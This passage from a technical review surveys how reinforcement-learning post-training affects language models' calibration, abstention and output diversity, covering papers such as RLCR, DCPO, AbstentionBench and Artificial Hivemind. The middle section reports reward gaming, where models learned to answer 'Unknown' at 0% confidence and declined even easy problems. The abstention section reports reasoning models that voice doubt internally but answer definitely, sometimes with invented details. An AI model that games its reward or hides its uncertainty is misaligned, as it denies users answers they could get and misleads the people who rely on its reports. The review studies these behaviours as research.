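Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, accept that RLCR improves calibration but argue that training for accuracy and calibration at once makes a model less accurate. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics for about 120 steps, with its long-reasoning mode off and in groups of eight answers per problem. The figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with the model stating its confidence in words.

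| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.753 |

Here too, ordinary training lowered the calibration error and made the model's confidence less informative. Both studies suggest that the clearest loss is in telling right answers from wrong ones, and that a fall in calibration error can hide this loss.

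RLCR is 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO in this table. Ma and colleagues emphasise a larger gap, because GRPO scores 60.4% when they read its confidence from token probabilities instead of asking it to state a number. Having to state a number seems to lower the GRPO model's accuracy by three points alone. In the like-for-like comparison, RLCR scored 7.2 points lower than GRPO on the small AIME24 set and 4.2 lower on AIME25, but between 1.6 and 3.0 points higher on the other three benchmarks. On three programming benchmarks it scored 1.3 to 5.3 points below GRPO, though part of that gap may also come from asking for a number.

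Ma and colleagues argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. Training for accuracy makes right answers more likely, and since these tend to come with higher confidence, average confidence rises when it needs to fall. However, the argument in the main text holds the accuracy target fixed, while in training, rising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. A conflict between the two gradients at one point in training can slow learning without changing the best policy, which in Damani and colleagues' proof is both accurate and calibrated. Ma and colleagues also claim that the optimum of plain reward maximisation must put all its probability on a single answer, but this need not hold when several answers tie for the highest reward.

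DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) scores two parts of a reply separately. The reasoning and the answer receive the usual advantage for correctness. The tokens that state the confidence receive an advantage based on how close the stated number is to a target, which blends the correctness of that answer with the success rate of its group. If three of eight answers are right, the group part of the target is 37.5%. Including the group rate makes the target steadier than one based only on whether the single answer is right, which would always be 0 or 1.

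DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the error rose to 0.258. This is better evidence for their design than the comparison with RLCR. The calibration figures need some caution, because the paper's measure of overconfidence exceeds the full calibration error in several rows. That should be impossible by definition, since the measure counts only the bins where confidence is too high.

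Tan and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy across more datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with various rewards, including RLCR's. The table gives accuracy on medium-difficulty questions from DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and from a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | HotpotQA, modified | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.5% | 39.4% |
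| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training with RLCR's reward stayed within about two points of correctness-only training at every reported difficulty level. The rewards below it in the table failed, as the arithmetic predicts. With the squared error doubled, an answer whose stated confidence matches its probability p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. At 30% it earns −0.12, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states 0% confidence. Some of the models therefore learned to reply "Unknown" and state 0%.

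Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. On hard questions it looks a lot like abstention, and a user might welcome a model that declines whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. But the trained models declined far more often than that. On DeepMath, the model with the doubled penalty gave up on almost everything, including easy problems that the correctness-only model solved 53% of the time. One reward that meets all of Tan and colleagues' theoretical conditions still lowered accuracy on medium DeepMath problems to 22.6%.

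### GRPO and chance outcomes

The training algorithm can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied questions whose outcome is partly random, such as whether an experiment will show an effect. The model predicts a probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model predicts the true probability.

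The problem comes from step 3 of the GRPO update, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a group contains predictions of 60%, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the three log scores are close together. If it doesn't, they are more than twice as far apart, because the logarithm falls steeply at low probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both cases on the same scale, which shrinks the extra penalty for overconfidence. The average advantages are as follows.

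| Prediction | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 80% | −0.012 | +0.45 |

The division makes the update favour a prediction of 80% most, whereas without it the update would reinforce only the true probability. Once predictions reach 80%, the imbalance is larger, so the next updates push them even further.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a tiny model that chose a percentage from 1 to 99 for each of 20 categories of question. GRPO drove every prediction to one end of the scale, with a calibration error of 0.24. The error was at most 0.005 for PPO, for RLOO (which compares each answer with the average of the others), and for GRPO without its division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether perturbing one gene in a cell would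 strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 or less with the other three methods. Accuracy was 67% or 68% for all four, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the difference in calibration.

This result concerns a particular reward and random outcomes, so it doesn't explain why training with a right-or-wrong checker makes models overconfident in mathematics. It is relevant to the RLCR experiments, though. Damani and colleagues dropped the division, as did Tan and colleagues, but the GRPO formula that Ma and colleagues give includes it. If Ma and colleagues kept it in their version of RLCR, they tested a slightly different method from Damani and colleagues.

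### Training on problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured abstention. They took about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and used OpenAI's o3-mini model to make some of them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. When they checked a sample by hand, about 87% of the altered problems had no answer. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know.

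Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO, so GRPO's division can't have caused the results. Before training, the models declined to answer roughly 0 to 20% of the time on average, and ordinary training on answerable problems eliminated most of these refusals. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% of the time to 8%. They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In the table, accuracy is the simple average over five mathematics benchmarks.

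| Model | Declines unanswerable problems, ordinary training | Declines, with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

Accuracy fell by two to four points on average, and by up to ten on the 40 problems of AMC23. The smallest model barely learned to decline with this share of unanswerable training problems, but declined about 90% of the time when the share was 30%. Larger shares reduced some models' accuracy substantially. When half the problems were unanswerable, Llama's accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

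These rates are far above the models' starting rates, so the extra problems taught a new behaviour more than they restored an old one. A refusal also earns 1 only when the problem has no answer. It earns 0 when the problem has an answer, even if the model can't find it, so models still have an incentive to bluff on hard problems.

The 7-billion-parameter models, trained only on mathematics, declined to answer 94% and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence of a general skill. But the evaluation includes no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than a mathematics problem would score just as well.

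### Abstention across 20 datasets

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of situations, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions that have false premises, ask about events too recent for the model to know, or lack essential information. One example gives a dog's dose of medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. A good reply can ask for the weight or give a partial answer. Another language model judges whether each reply counts as abstaining, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample.

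Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were trained from, even on mathematics and science. This figure is widely cited, but it is little evidence of what reinforcement learning does, because both models learned to reason by imitating written reasoning traces. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because it has public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Overall, post-training made it abstain more often than its base model, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, RLVR, used PPO with a right-or-wrong reward and lowered abstention. So SFT and preference training can build a model's ability to decline, and RLVR can then remove part of it.

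Longer reasoning generally raised accuracy and reduced abstention further. Kirichenko and colleagues also found replies in which the reasoning expressed doubt but the final answer was definite, sometimes after the model had invented the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that the models' recognition of unsolvable problems is suppressed in their answers. The improvement that Kirichenko and colleagues got from a carefully written system prompt is consistent with this, though they doubt that a prompt repairs the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

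### Reasoning models that state confidence well

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built from the same four 32-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a question, considered how sure it was, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of the six have identical figures on every dataset, which looks like a copying error, so the true count is uncertain.)

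Higher accuracy can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage in judging their own confidence. On a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly and its ordinary counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the lower calibration error (0.21 against 0.25) and the higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). Yoon and colleagues attribute the benefit to slow thinking, in which a model tries alternatives, checks itself and backtracks. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and got worse when they removed these steps. Ordinary models' calibration also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

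Yoon and colleagues asked every model to state its confidence as a number, while *AbstentionBench* tests whether a model points out a problem without being asked. A model can be good at the first task and bad at the second. Yoon and colleagues also used a different baseline, comparing reasoning models with assistants that had already been through post-training and were very overconfident. One of these assistants, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, put its confidence at 85% or 95% on more than 80% of trivia questions.

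One pair of models in their results comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen had learned long reasoning by imitation, and the developers of OR1-Preview trained it further with reinforcement learning. On trivia, calibration error rose slightly, from 0.042 to 0.052, as did AUROC, from 0.78 to 0.80. The Brier score improved on five of the six datasets. In contrast, the model in Damani and colleagues' experiment ended up expressing certainty about every answer. The two models reasoned very differently. Replies from Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model averaged only 92 tokens, which leaves little room to reconsider an answer.

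## Variety in writing and opinion across training stages and deployed models

Studies of open-ended writing compare a model's replies with one another because requests such as "write a bedtime story" have no single correct answer.

### Measuring variety without an answer key

Most of these studies use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is near 1 for close paraphrases and near 0 for unrelated texts. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies to each prompt and calculated their semantic diversity, which is the average distance between all pairs:

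$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),$$

where K is the number of replies and e_i is the embedding of reply i. They also converted the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs, called the Vendi score. The calculation puts the similarities in a K × K table, divides it by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and show how the variation splits among independent directions. The score is then

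$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The table applies both measures to invented sets of 16 stories, in which any two stories are either identical or have nothing in common.

| 16 stories | Semantic diversity | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| 15 the same, one different | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Two groups of eight | 0.53 | 2 |
| All different | 1 | 16 |

One unusual story out of 16 barely raises the effective number. Both measures therefore reflect the typical replies and are poor at detecting the loss of a rare one.

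### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and answering contested questions. The versions belong to three lines of training that share a base model. The Think models are trained to reason at length before answering, the Instruct models are trained to answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers compared only the final answers, after removing any written reasoning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

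| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in the Think and Instruct lines happened before reinforcement learning. Across all tasks, the effective number of distinct replies fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models.

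The training data seem to matter at least as much as the method. The Think line's SFT examples came from just two models, while the Instruct line's came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, so its 38% is a net loss, after the model first lost 62% and then regained 24 points when it trained on the broader data. SFT therefore narrowed the model's outputs with one dataset and widened them with the other. One of the two models that produced the Think data, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the loss at the SFT stage may therefore be narrowing copied from DeepSeek-R1, but none of these experiments tests this.

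Some large effects of reinforcement learning don't show in the averages. On GSM8K's word problems, the reinforcement learning stage lowered the Instruct line's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, just after DPO had raised it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this drop to a checker that concentrates probability on the dominant way of solving such problems. In the Think line, reinforcement learning slightly raised diversity on most tasks, perhaps because so little remained after SFT.

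RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm, because these models had learned little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on a single try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half of the base model's diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues also rank the rewards by how much diversity they preserve, with rewards for following instructions at 99% and rewards for working code at 88%. The 99% depends heavily on one code-reading task, where diversity doubled. Without that task, it would be about 93%, slightly below the figure for the model trained with mathematics rewards.

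Another experiment tested whether reasoning before answering makes the answers alike. The researchers forced the Think models to skip their reasoning. Diversity hardly changed on most tasks, but it rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and roughly doubled on summaries of two sets of news articles. The researchers concluded that the loss of diversity is in the weights and that skipping the reasoning never restores variety, but their summary results contradict the second claim. The extra variety may not be worth much, because a language model that judged the summaries rated those written without reasoning far lower on one of the news sets.

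### Lost errors and lost good answers

Some of the lost diversity had come from the base model's mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by comparing the drop in D over all 16 answers with the drop over the correct ones alone. For example, if D falls by 0.10 over all answers and by 0.06 over correct ones, 60% of the loss is narrowing among correct answers, and the other 40% is variety that wrong answers had supplied.

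| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The tasks probably differ because some allow more correct answers than others. A poem without commas can be written in countless ways, so a model can lose a lot of variety among its correct answers. A small programming exercise has fewer correct answers, and a base model's failed programs can differ in many ways.

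The low figures for code may also reflect the measure, since an embedding model for ordinary prose can miss differences between programs. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared the structure of correct programs, on a scale where 1 means that two programs share no parts. They quote 0.53 for the Think model on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base model on MBPP. The difference suggests substantial narrowing, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different benchmarks.

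The correct answers were not very varied, even from the base model. They amounted to 1.7 effective outputs for the base model and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the finished models on most of these tasks, even though the finished models had more correct answers to compare.

Narrowing also affects majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common final answer is used. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. It raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, but that model was already right 93% of the time and could have gained at most seven. A fairer comparison uses two models that were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 points for the Think model without its reasoning.

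The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and Karouzos and colleagues treat this as the reason it gained more from majority voting. That explanation can't be quite right, because all correct answers to an algebra problem count as votes for the same result, however the model reached them. The gain depends on how much the wrong answers differ from each other. If a model is right 49% of the time and its errors are spread over many numbers, the right answer wins nearly every vote. If its errors are all the same number, the wrong answer wins slightly more often than the right one. Variety among correct answers probably goes along with variety among errors.

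On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. A model that repeats the same misconception 16 times looks unanimous.

### Stories and contested questions

The base model's outputs varied most when it wrote stories, with 6.9 effective outputs per prompt, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Semantic diversity on the same prompts shows when the loss occurred.

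| | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Instruct | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for about 2% of the total fall in variety in the Think line and 7% in the Instruct line. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

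The narrower models wrote better individual stories, according to a language model judge that preferred theirs to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the judge compared one story with another, so it couldn't penalise a model for writing nearly the same story 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who counted only high-quality outputs and found more diversity in preference-trained models. A base model's total variety therefore overstates how many good stories a reader could get from it.

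As the semantic diversity of the Think model's stories fell, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the loss is easy to miss in the wording. Karouzos and colleagues also ran a classifier that checks whether one text contradicts another, and different stories for the same prompt still tended to contradict each other. The finished models apparently told similar stories in different words, with some different events.

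On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, semantic diversity fell by 78% in both lines, almost entirely before reinforcement learning. On balance, the Think model's replies still contradicted one another, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether this means the Think model expresses a wider range of views or is incoherent.

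A model can score low on such questions without losing viewpoints. For example, a base model might argue for a wealth tax in half of its replies and against it in the other half, while an assistant sets out both cases every time. The assistant scores lower, but a user who reads only one reply sees both sides from the assistant and one from the base model. The score also doesn't measure whether a model could argue a different side on request.

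### One river, many models

Few companies publish intermediate checkpoints, so comparisons across training stages like these are rare. Audits of deployed models cover far more systems. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. For 100 of these requests, the study sampled 50 replies each from more than 70 models, and it reports 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to one request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same one word for word.

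Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of the replies. Reward models matched human ratings less well on replies that raters disagreed about, even when overall quality was comparable. This matters because even a small gap in reward during preference training can lead a model to stop producing one of two equally good replies.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much of this similarity reflects a loss of ideas. They mainly object to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used, which was pairs of replies to unrelated requests, with a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Two replies to the same request share a topic and usually a similar length and tone, so they would be much more similar than that even if their ideas were quite different.

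Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of replies to the same request, *Artificial Hivemind* reports 61.2% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share found among pairs with different ideas, so the models do converge, but the original baseline exaggerated the effect.

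The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time, where a plot of the replies shows one group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 replies from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the replies were even more concentrated than it implied. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that they tested on newer models. (The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the version they quote. It describes two visually prominent regions in a plot, and it notes that unrelated requests aren't a matched baseline.)

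Neither study compares the models with people. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so nine times out of ten may be making the comparison as often as people do, or more often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies to three prompts, but dropped the results because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Naming a tree

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem of similarity scores by asking for a single word. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

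Parikh scores each model by its average surprisal, which measures how unusual its answers are among those of the other models. Apart from a small correction for answers that nobody else gave, the surprisal of an answer a is

$$-\log_2\,(\text{share of the other models' answers that are } a).$$

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and 4 bits if a sixteenth do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score in the census, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 has the highest, 5.30. Assistants from the major laboratories tend to score low, while lightly trained models and those with an added persona tend to score high.

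Parikh also compared the census with an older psychological study in which American students listed members of a category, using each student's first answer. The most common answer had a larger share among models than among students in 18 of 20 categories, averaging 69% against 36%. Among the students, 31% named oak as their first tree and 14% named orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange. The comparison is imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could and came from a narrow group around 2004. Even so, the gap is large, and it remains when each model is counted only once.

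The models' most frequent answers averaged 63% of the total. They would have averaged 12% if the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' preference for them.

### Why an audit can't identify the cause

An audit measures the combined effects of every training stage and the settings that the provider chose. For 25 models in the census that can answer with or without reasoning, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with their usual settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning switched off. The provider can also control the randomness. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make a model give nearly the same answer every time, the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before.

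The lightly trained models in the census also differ from the major assistants in size, age and maker, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate a cause. Two DeepSeek models allow a more controlled comparison because both descend from the same pretraining run. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, while V3.2, which had further training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, scored 3.23 bits. A later model with more reinforcement learning can therefore give less conventional answers than its predecessor, although much of the gap disappears at a temperature of 0. The difference arose after pretraining, but the census data aren't enough to determine which part of the later training caused it.

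Parikh tested this more directly by giving the same prompts to three series of models with a published checkpoint for every training stage. The table shows how often each checkpoint gave the most common answer in the census.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

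Reinforcement learning lowered the figure by a point in every series, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 12 to 31 points. Part of that increase occurred simply because the model learned to answer questions.

### Preferences that base models already have

In *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that base models outperform aligned ones on tasks that call for unpredictable outputs. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the preferences behind aligned models' narrower outputs are already in the base model, and that later training reveals and strengthens them.

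When the Llama 3.1 base model continued the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added to the start of the text, 87% of its metaphors were about a river. With the same addition, the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors, respectively.

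The two papers are compatible if a base model can write in many voices, the assistant's voice is a narrow one, and post-training makes the model use that voice nearly all the time. The narrowness may not come from human writing, though, because modern pretraining data can include text by earlier assistants. A base model may have learned from that text that assistants like rivers.

Parikh found similar evidence without having the base models generate answers. For each category, he took the six or so most common census answers and measured the probability that each base model gave them. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with about 17% by chance. For the largest model, SFT left the 68% figure unchanged but raised the favourite's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%. Here SFT moved probability toward answers the model already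 preferred, as the earlier derivations predict for reward training.

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether SFT can change which comparison a model uses most. They trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics, and then added one metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison for that topic, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of replies. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison made up only 1% to 12% of replies. The model did not adopt comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

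SFT can introduce a preference, although they conclude from this that it can only amplify existing ones. In a follow-up, the model learned an implausible comparison for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it among roughly a thousand examples. Another example is "serendipity", which the Olmo 3.1 base model never gave in 199 answers when asked to pick a word. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, although only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word. DPO then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

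Fortier and colleagues gave the 100 *Artificial Hivemind* requests to four Olmo and Tülu models. Most of the similarity between replies was present after SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning added little. The requests with the most uniform replies after SFT also had the most uniform replies at later stages. Fortier and colleagues describe the replies as already converging because most requests had an average similarity above 0.7, but Schaeffer and colleagues found about that much similarity between replies with different ideas. The comparison between stages is therefore more informative than the level of similarity.

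All of these pipelines use DPO for preference training and then RLVR, so they provide little evidence about RLHF, which rewards the writing itself. Karouzos and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF reduced variety both among replies to one prompt and across prompts. They also cite evidence that the loss occurs at different stages. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop in the variety of stories at DPO, while O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step.

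The order of the stages also affects the result. Reinforcement learning that follows a narrow SFT stage has little variety left to remove, so its small share of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 doesn't show how much it would have removed from a more varied model. A good test would reward an initially varied model for its writing, but the RL-Zero models, which started out varied, were not rewarded for better stories.

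## Attempts to restore what was lost

A model that compares time to a river nine times out of ten may still be able to write other metaphors for it. If a different prompt elicits them, training had only suppressed them. If they return only after more training, the model may have lost the ability to write them and relearned it, or they may have been too unlikely to appear with the prompts tried so far.

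The speed of recovery helps to show whether a model still had a skill or had to learn it again. If a model first needed 5,000 updates to learn a skill but regains it in 50, it probably kept most of it. Researchers can test this by giving the same retraining to a model that never had the skill and seeing whether it learns as fast. If the retrained model ends up better than the original, at least the improvement beyond the original level must be new.

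Lighter interventions can also add outside information. Zhou and Li supplied openings in their Countdown experiments that specified the model's first move, and their blended layers included parameters from an earlier checkpoint.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss of variety to the people who rate replies for preference training. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, where "typical" means more probable under a base model. If the reward is the true quality u plus a bonus α log π₀ for typical text, the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

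$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

Among answers of equal quality, any exponent above 1 makes the common ones more common. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so four correct methods used 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time end up being used about 86%, 10%, 2% and 2% of the time.

Verbalized Sampling is a remedy that requires only a prompt. The prompt asks the model for five responses, each with a probability, drawn either from the full range of possible answers or only from those with a probability below 10%. The reasoning is that when a model is asked for a coffee joke, the most typical reply is one particular joke, but when it is asked for five jokes with probabilities, the most typical reply is a varied set.

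When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", they got three in a row about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, they got one about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses during a song.

Verbalized Sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Zhang and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on poems after each training stage. The base model's semantic diversity was 45.4%. With direct requests, it fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout, including after the final RLVR stage. A prompt alone therefore brought diversity to about two thirds of the base model's level, so much of the variety missing from direct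 requests had been suppressed rather than removed. However, a model writing five poems in a single reply can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, which it can't do when each poem is sampled separately.

Verbalized Sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, but the probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain request for a list, and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. Poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities made more difference there. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on simple questions with many valid answers. When the model could give up to 100 answers, its responses covered 92.8% of the valid ones with a plain request for all of them and 77.6% with the original Verbalized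 Sampling prompt.

Prompting does not fully restore lost variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked released Qwen and Llama assistants for several different stories in one reply. This generally increased variety, but the assistants remained less varied than their base models.

The prompt also costs more to use, because the model generates five stories when the user wants one. The standard version lowered the judged quality of the writing, though less in larger models. On questions such as "Name a US state", nearly all the answers were still correct.

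### Power sampling from a base model

Another approach tries to match a trained model's accuracy by sampling differently from the base model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescale the results to add up to one. The typicality bonus in Zhang and colleagues' formula performs the same operation, but Karan and Du apply it deliberately.

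Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model has one possible answer that begins with "a", with a probability of 40%, and three that begin with "b", at 20% each. With a power of 2, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for "a" and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for "b", so "a" rises from 40% to 57%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the first token's probabilities instead, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 against 0.6² = 0.36, so "a" falls to 31%. Power sampling can therefore favour an opening that leads to one very probable answer, even when another opening is more probable overall.

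Calculating the new distribution exactly would require adding up every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution through repeated small changes:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens from the base model at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the two versions by their sharpened probabilities, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one. A version that comes out ahead always replaces the old one, and a version that comes out behind sometimes does.
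4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then generate the next block.

The table shows single-try accuracy for two of the three models. GRPO training used only mathematics problems. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
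| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

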